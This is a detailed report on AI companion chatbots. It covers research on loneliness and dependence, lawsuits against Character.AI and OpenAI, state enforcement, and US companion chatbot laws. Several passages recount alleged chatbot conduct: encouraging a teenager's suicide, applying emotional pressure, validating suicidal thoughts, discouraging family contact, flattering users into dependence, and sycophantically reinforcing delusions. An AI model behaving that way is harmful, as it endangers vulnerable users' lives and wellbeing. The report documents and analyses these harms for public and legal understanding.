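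The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

### How relief and dependence can both be true

An AI companion can relieve someone's loneliness every evening without reducing it over a year. De Freitas and colleagues measured the change between the start and end of a chat, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked about loneliness in general, with statements such as "I have nobody to talk to". Both teams would be right about a user whose loneliness falls from seven to five out of ten during each chat and is back at seven by the next evening.

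The relief may lead to dependence. A person who feels better after a chat has a reason to open the app the next time they feel bad, and may then call a friend less often. If the friend drifts away, the person has fewer alternatives and needs the companion more. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes a related mechanism, in which a chatbot comforts students but its undemanding support is also associated with more discomfort in real encounters, which may later make them lonelier. This is plausible, but no trial has followed people through the whole sequence.

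Attachment may also carry over from one product to the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion users a generic chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, the users had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. If this is typical, existing users might still become attached to a companion after its operator removed some of its most appealing features.

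Effects probably differ between people too, though survey findings conflict on who benefits. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, but that more dependent users were lonelier than less dependent ones.

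### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

Lonely people have more reason to use a companion, so a survey would find more loneliness among companion users even if companions had no effect. De Freitas and colleagues make this point about an earlier survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student. Something else, such as bereavement, illness or job loss, could also cause both the loneliness and the use.

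The finding about heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial has the same problem, because participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot but chose how long to talk to it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then talked to ChatGPT every night. Fang told reporters that the team was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

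In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. If hours of use caused the loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most.

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by surveying the same people repeatedly, because a cause has to come before its effect. For *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, which they measured with a single question about emotional isolation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness may also have led people to chatbots, so the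 two could reinforce each other.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at first tended to remain heavy users, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. The same pattern would appear if people had turned to Character.AI because they had lost friends during the year. Use at the start did not by itself predict wellbeing a year later.

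Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up survey, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Those who returned had reported lower wellbeing and less intensive use in the first survey than those who did not. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but they could not correct for any they did not measure.

### Transcripts and forum posts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Character.AI and Replika chats donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play, for signs of emotional overreliance such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the companion on personal decisions. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages, while visible harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. A safeguard that reacted to every sign would therefore interrupt many conversations in which no harm was apparent. But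 the figure for harm may be too low, because a transcript won't show that a user has stopped seeing friends unless the user mentions it, and people may be reluctant to donate their worst conversations.

Some of the clearest accounts of distress after losing access to a companion app come from users of Soulmate, which shut down. In research cited by Nguyen and colleagues, some of these users described losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems.

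Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted almost as many reported harms (10,852) as benefits (11,245). Posts about AI "coaches" were more likely than posts about romantic companions to describe damage to offline relationships or personal goals. For the largest community, the researchers took only posts with a popularity score above 25, so the sample partly reflects what other members liked to read.

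The main study of teenagers' accounts, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), also uses Reddit. It started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and ended with quotations from 3,930 of those posts. The teenagers described using companions for comfort, to explore their identity or to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described losing interest in other people, falling behind at school and finding it hard to stop. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

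The writers' ages are unknown, so a language model used clues in the text, such as exams, parents and stated ages, to estimate whether each writer was likely to be between 13 and 17. When the researchers checked the model on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct by their standard, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Selection is a more serious problem, and even a perfect classifier would not have fixed it. The researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model that extracted the quotations to prioritise dependence. A teenager who chats to a character for a week, gets bored and deletes the app has little reason to post about it, and this search would probably have missed any post they did write.

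Such posts are good evidence that an experience exists and of how people understand it. They can alert researchers to problems that questionnaires don't cover, such as grief when an update changes a character. They can't show how common the experience is or whether the companion caused it, so a legislature shouldn't use the number of posts to estimate how many teenagers are dependent.

### Delusions and suicide

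Loss of human contact, with slightly more loneliness, is the only harm to users that a randomised trial of everyday use supports. People in that trial gave up general assistants rather than companion products. The evidence for emotional dependence consists of correlations, transcripts and users' own accounts. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

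Claims about delusions, violence and suicide rest on individual cases. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) draw on press reports and on patients two of them have treated in British clinics for emerging psychosis or mania. They suggest that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can strengthen a false belief, and that when the user then expresses the belief more firmly, the chatbot adapts to that too.

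The researchers tested this mechanism in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of a language model played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each one's paranoia increased the other's. No humans took part, so the simulation shows that a chatbot can become more paranoid in this way, but not that this makes anyone ill. Dohnány and colleagues accept that causality is hard to infer from the cases.

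An individual case can be strong evidence about one person, especially when the full conversation survives, and courts have begun to examine such records in suits by bereaved families. Estimating the risk to other users is harder because, among millions of them, some will become psychotic or die by suicide for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. To find out whether companions raise the rates of psychosis and suicide, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them.

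### Children and teenagers

All the trials described here enrolled adults or university students. As of December 2026, no randomised trial of companion chatbots with minors appears to have been published. A study in JAMA Pediatrics found that young people who used AI for emotional reasons tended to be more distressed. But the study surveyed them only once, so it can't show whether the distress or the AI use came first, as uOttawa explains.

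At least one large study has followed adolescents over time. Among its 3,843 participants, who were about 13 on average, the share dependent on AI rose from 17% in the first survey to 24% in the second. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the view that troubled teenagers turn to AI, but the study covered AI in general and did not examine companion chatbots separately.

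Some findings on adults probably apply to children better than others. There is no obvious reason why a 16-year-old wouldn't also feel better after a sympathetic chat. But the lack of measurable harm to adults after three weeks of Replika is much less reassuring about children, because harm to them could take a different form. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), a researcher named Ha says that relationship skills develop in the teenage years through small moments of social connection. A 13-year-old who spends a year confiding in a companion may miss some practice at making up after a quarrel, which a 40-year-old has usually already learned to do. A loneliness questionnaire after three weeks would not detect this loss. Nobody has yet measured it, but the possibility is a reason for caution. The text-based trials offer almost no guidance on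 children too young to read.

It would be hard to justify giving a companion to a child who has never used one to see whether it does harm. A version of Zhao and colleagues' trial would be easier to justify. With their parents' permission, teenagers who already use companions could stop for two weeks while others carried on, and researchers could compare how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with friends. Any who were strongly attached would need support while they stopped, because the trial itself could distress them.

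## Lawsuits by families and governments

Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, before any state had a companion chatbot law. Their lawyers relied mainly on product liability, the law of defective goods. A family has to prove that the company supplied a product, that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, that this caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the company was careless, but most families also claim negligence, which does.

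### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14. The defendants were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. They asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of it go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a valid claim. The events below are therefore Garcia's allegations, and Conway's conclusions are rulings on law.

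Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, which told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. Some of his chats were sexual. Within months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" right away. It encouraged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

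### Product, defect, cause and damage

Character Technologies argued that the product liability claims should fail because its app was a service, not a product. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. They had rejected suits over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, and over the *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Judge Conway relied instead on a Florida case about the taxi app Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the alleged fault lay in the app itself and not in any idea it conveyed.

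Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product when a claim concerns defects in the app but not when the claim concerns ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of alleged defects were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

The mannerisms are hard to classify as either design or speech. Making a character say "Uhm" is a design choice, but "Uhm" is also part of what the character says, and it is unclear which category a declaration of love would fall into. The missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but Sewell was 14 and the app accepted 12-year-olds, so a check would have helped him only if the company had also given teenagers a different product.

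The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or read the warnings that come with software. In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored a warning or already knew of the danger loses this kind of claim, because a better warning would have changed nothing. Garcia alleged that if she had known of the danger, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for more help, and Conway found that sufficient. On the negligence claim, Conway rejected the idea that the company had a special duty like a hospital's toward a patient in its custody, but held that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it.

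Causation would probably have been the hardest part to prove at trial. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, which was enough to let the case continue. A jury would also have heard about Sewell's diagnoses and the confiscated phone, and would have had to interpret a mixed set of messages. An analysis of the California Legislature's bill *SB 243* (2025) reproduces an earlier chat in which Sewell said he sometimes thought about suicide. The character told him not to talk like that, then added that it would die if it lost him. The company could have quoted the first part in its defence, and Garcia could have quoted the second as evidence of emotional pressure.

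Nobody disputed that the law compensates for a death. Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on Garcia herself, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and the alleged conduct was aimed at her son, Sewell. Someone whom a companion AI had made lonelier or emotionally dependent, but who had no physical injury, would have a much weaker case than Garcia's. Conway allowed a claim that the defendants had unjustly profited from Sewell's $9.99 monthly subscription and his personal data.

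### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that they cited a long line of decisions dismissing suits against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive what Character.AI's characters tell them.

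Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert those of her young male customers. She noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no such rights of its own. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she thought it had only compared the output to video games and social media. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

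Conway drew on a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". That is narrower than finding that it is not speech, and it left her free to change her mind later.

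Free-speech advocates attacked the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case page from the civil liberties group FIRE, described the judge's analysis as cursory. They have a point about listeners, since users read a character's messages as meaningful language, whoever or whatever composed them. Operators also make a human choice about expression when they write the instructions that give a character its personality. But even if the Constitution protected every message, it would not necessarily protect an operator's failure to check ages.

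### Google's part

Google neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and argued that the case against it should therefore end. Garcia responded that Google had supplied an essential component. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational language model at Google, which refused to release it on safety and fairness grounds. They left in 2021 to found their own company, and Google later provided it with specialised computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both men.

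Conway held that these allegations could make Google liable as a component maker. They could also support a claim that Google knowingly helped another company distribute a defective product, since its researchers' earlier work on the dangers of such models was evidence of what it knew. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app. No court settled that dispute.

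### The settlements and the Texas families

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, including Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the filings disclosed no terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements.

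The Texas suit, filed in December 2024, involved two children who survived. One was a 17-year-old boy with autism whose parents alleged that he lost about 20 pounds and withdrew from his family as he grew attached to a chatbot that encouraged him to harm himself. When he complained that his parents were limiting his access, the chatbot reportedly expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents after years of abuse. The other was a girl whose family said she began using the app at nine and encountered sexual content there.

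A mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had insisted on private arbitration of her son's claim, citing terms he had accepted at 15 that limited its liability to $100. Companies have used such terms against adult customers for decades, but it is much more doubtful that they bind a child.

A settlement involves no finding that a company did anything wrong. It also prevents an appeal, so Conway's ruling remains the opinion of one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits and warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

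### Raine v. OpenAI

More suits followed. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to being his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

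OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It added that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Product law generally expects a manufacturer to plan for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would ignore its terms, which weakens the misuse defence. The earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious obstacle for the parents because they bear directly on causation.

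Raine is now one of a group of cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination means that one judge oversees the preparations for trial, but it is not a ruling on liability. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

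The motion for coordination discussed eight of the suits (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Five concerned deaths, including those of three adults aged 23, 26 and 48. These cases could therefore establish what a chatbot company owes to adult users, which the Garcia case could not have done. In October 2026 lawyers filed four more suits that they expect to join the group, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, brought over the death of a 15-year-old.

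### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must reply, but to force them to change their products, the commission would have to bring a case or negotiate a settlement. An earlier study of this kind, on social media and video streaming, took nearly four years to produce a report.

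State attorneys general went to court sooner. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the filing in Garcia's case. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing its app as safe while exposing minors to sexual content and self-harm material, offering chatbots modelled on characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and collecting children's data without their parents' consent. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 7 December.

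A state that sues for deception can compare what the company told parents with how the product behaved, and does not have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death. Judge Conway had already let Garcia proceed with a similar claim about characters that insisted they were real people.

Kentucky may not collect much money even if it wins. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million and blaming high development costs. Bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company. A state can still enforce its consumer laws, but it must generally collect any penalty alongside the other creditors. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling its assets free of existing claims, so the buyers would not take on its old liabilities. Garcia's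 decision to sue Google as well now looks prudent.

The states' more urgent concern was what a buyer would do with the app and its chat logs. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that Character.AI had restricted chat for minors voluntarily and that a new owner could reverse this. By November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the app had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

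*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bidding for the platform and would pay over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. Character.ai promised not to transfer any under-18 user's account or data to Smirks and Pangs, but it can keep that promise only for users whose age it knows. It may transfer the account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. The sales still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

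### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms the states cite, which include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide. The states say even the app's age ratings of 12 and 13 are falsely reassuring. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

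One of the states' allegations, which directly concerns companionship, is that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence. Internal documents might prove that intention, but proving that the attempt succeeded would be harder, because trials of everyday use have so far found little sign that chatbots make people dependent. As in Kentucky's suit, the allegations about safety promises look easier to prove.

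Bernard and Hendrix observe that courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The courts may rule differently, and a company facing nine sets of demands has a reason to negotiate one settlement that changes the product everywhere. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August.

### Free speech and federal pre-emption

The First Amendment question that Garcia's settlement left open also applies to the state companion laws. A statute that lists the messages a chatbot may not send regulates content more openly than a suit over missing age checks does. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits a companion chatbot from flattering a child or suggesting that it has emotions. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, questions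 where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. An operator could argue that this makes the law unconstitutionally vague, because courts can strike down a law if people can't tell what it forbids.

In such a dispute, a state could cite Conway's doubt that a chatbot's output is speech, and the operator could cite her decision to let a chatbot company defend its users' right to receive that output. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it let Texas require pornographic websites to check ages. Age checks and factual notices are therefore probably easier to defend than limits on what a companion may tell a child.

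Companies also object on practical grounds. The California Legislature's analysis quotes the trade group TechNet arguing that a private right of action would expose operators to suits over a trivial glitch, such as one late reminder. TechNet preferred that only the attorney general enforce the law, which would have left families waiting for the state to act for them.

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, the state laws without any ruling on speech. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to drop it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Levy found that Congress was still doing little about AI in late October 2026,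 while states continued to pass laws.

Trump's order also excluded child safety laws from the proposed federal override. That exception would help New York defend rules on how companions treat children, but it would help much less with rules that protect lonely adults, which a state would have to defend on other grounds.

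## The American companion chatbot laws and whom they cover

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The legislature passed it as part of a much longer bill, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They must also have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law. The law contains no extra rules for children.

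On 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 and adds some duties toward minors. AB 1064 would have banned offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Hardly any operator could promise that its chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply, so the bill might have kept minors off most chatbots. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the original version also covered social scoring and some facial recognition. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on industry lobbying.

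Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure. The two sponsors dropped it after child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Two bills built on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy rules and audits. AB 2023 passed the Assembly by 66 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026) but stalled in the Senate. SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, and it regulates OpenAI, which had co-sponsored the measure.

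The final text of the bill is weaker than the June draft, which provided for yearly independent audits and a process for giving researchers anonymised audit data. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a first audit of existing chatbots by 2029 and another every two years, and it drops the researchers' access. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032, which probably exempts nearly every dedicated companion app until then. The loss of research access also matters because so little is known about how companions affect children.

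Other states had meanwhile passed their own laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws by 1 September 2026. Connecticut's law revives the idea behind AB 1064. It forbids an operator from offering a companion to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions.

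Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October 2026, banning twelve categories of chatbot behaviour with minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that California had built a system of assessments, audits and parental controls, whereas New York relied on broad prohibitions. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI, campaigned for the New York law.

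### What applies now and what starts in 2027

As of early December 2026, New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 and a Hawaii law are in force. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, and newer laws in California and New York, take effect during 2027.

| Law | Start | Users it protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Everyone | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
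| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties toward known minors until the end of 2026 | Injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Age rule 1 January 2027, most other duties 1 July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |

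A family may find it harder to sue under Adam's Law than under SB 243. Under Adam's Law, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The law provides no fixed sum for a family that can prove a violation but little measurable loss.

The staggered dates in Adam's Law also leave a six-month gap in which California will have no companion chatbot rules specifically about how a chatbot treats a user the operator knows is a child. The law's first section rewrites the part of SB 243 that lists operators' duties and leaves out all three that applied to known minors: disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, reminding the user every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The section has no start date of its own, so the deletion takes effect on California's default date, 1 January 2027, but the replacement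 duties don't become operative until 1 July.

Starting in January, operators have a new duty to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. But those protections don't take effect until July, so until then an operator that learns a user is 14 owes that user nothing extra under Adam's Law. The parts of SB 243 that protect all users remain in force, including the crisis protocol and the right to sue. Operators must still warn that companions may not suit some minors.

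The gap looks accidental. The trade group TechNet had complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243. Deleting the old duties removes the overlap, but the legislature could have delayed the deletion until July. A separate bill would have kept the duties toward known minors and tightened the duty on sexual content. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows that this separate bill went to the inactive file on 30 August.

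The practical effect may be small, because operators have already built the notices and filters, and New York's second law will require stricter limits from many of the same companies starting 1 January. An operator that switched off its sexual content filter for Californian teenagers would also risk a suit like Megan Garcia's. Still, a family whose child was harmed in March 2027 could not rely on the deleted duties.

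### The definition, clause by clause

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot must be an AI system with "a natural language interface", meaning that users can talk or type to it in ordinary words. A Tamagotchi, which has only three buttons, does not qualify. The system must also give "adaptive, human-like responses", as modern language models easily do. A recorded message would not meet this requirement, and Hello Barbie, which spoke scripted lines, would have been a closer case.

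The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This clause is the most important because it covers what the product can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Advertising a chatbot as an office assistant doesn't exempt its operator if lonely people can also use it as a friend.

The last clause explains how a system might meet those needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (human traits such as a name, a voice or apparent feelings) and by being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The word "including" is ambiguous. It often introduces examples, in which case a chatbot without memory could still qualify. But the legislature would hardly have needed to exempt smart speakers that do not sustain relationships if the clause were only an illustration. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, treat the ability to recall past interactions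 as necessary. Adam's Law keeps the same definition.

Replika meets every part of the definition of a companion chatbot. A general chatbot with memory, such as ChatGPT, probably does too, since it converses like a person, can recall earlier chats and will keep a user company on request. California exempts bots for customer service, productivity, research and technical help, but only if people use them for nothing else, so a chatbot that both drafts emails and consoles its user is not exempt.

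A game character is exempt if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A scripted blacksmith that talks only about swords is exempt. If the blacksmith runs on a language model and a player can get it to talk about her parents' divorce, it loses the exemption, but the law applies only if it also meets the main definition.

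The smart speaker exemption covers a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers and plays the radio should qualify, but one that remembers last night's conversation and asks how the job interview went would not. Even a speaker without memory might fail the emotional test if it tells children bedtime stories. The exemption does not cover the same assistant in a phone app, because an app is not a stand-alone device.

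New York's 2025 definition is much narrower. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these three features with "and", an operator might argue that removing the unprompted questions takes its product outside the law. The law also exempts systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, and the operator of a general chatbot could plausibly claim this exemption.

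New York's 2026 law is much broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it has memory, a personality or a relationship with the user. It does not exempt games or smart speakers, and it exempts customer service and research bots only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

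| Product | California | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General chatbot with memory | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| Game character | No, if it cannot leave the subject of the game | Only with all three features | Yes, if it runs on generative AI |
| Smart speaker | No, if it forms no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions | Only with all three features | Yes, if it runs on generative AI |

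Most other states, like California, cover a chatbot only if it has human traits and a relationship with the user over multiple interactions. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", usually with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

Broad definitions can restrict useful products. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the 2026 law would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors. The enacted law bans features rather than whole products, so a tutoring bot can stay on sale to teenagers. But one banned feature is implying a professional relationship with the user, which a bot that presents itself as a child's maths teacher might do.

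A narrow definition would miss more of the companion use the laws are meant to address, because so much of it happens on general chatbots. California's capability test seems the better compromise because it covers general chatbots that can act as a friend without also covering every shop's returns assistant.

### When the duties toward minors begin

Most of the stricter duties apply only when the product is a companion chatbot and the user is a minor. The states differ on how much an operator must know, or try to find out, about a user's age.

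SB 243's extra duties apply to a user the operator "knows is a minor". This actual knowledge standard gives operators a reason not to ask users their age, because a company that never collects birth dates can say it knew of no minors and so owed them no extra duties. It is also unclear whether an operator knows something a user has told only the chatbot. If a user types "I'm in eighth grade", the company's servers store the sentence, but perhaps no employee ever reads it.

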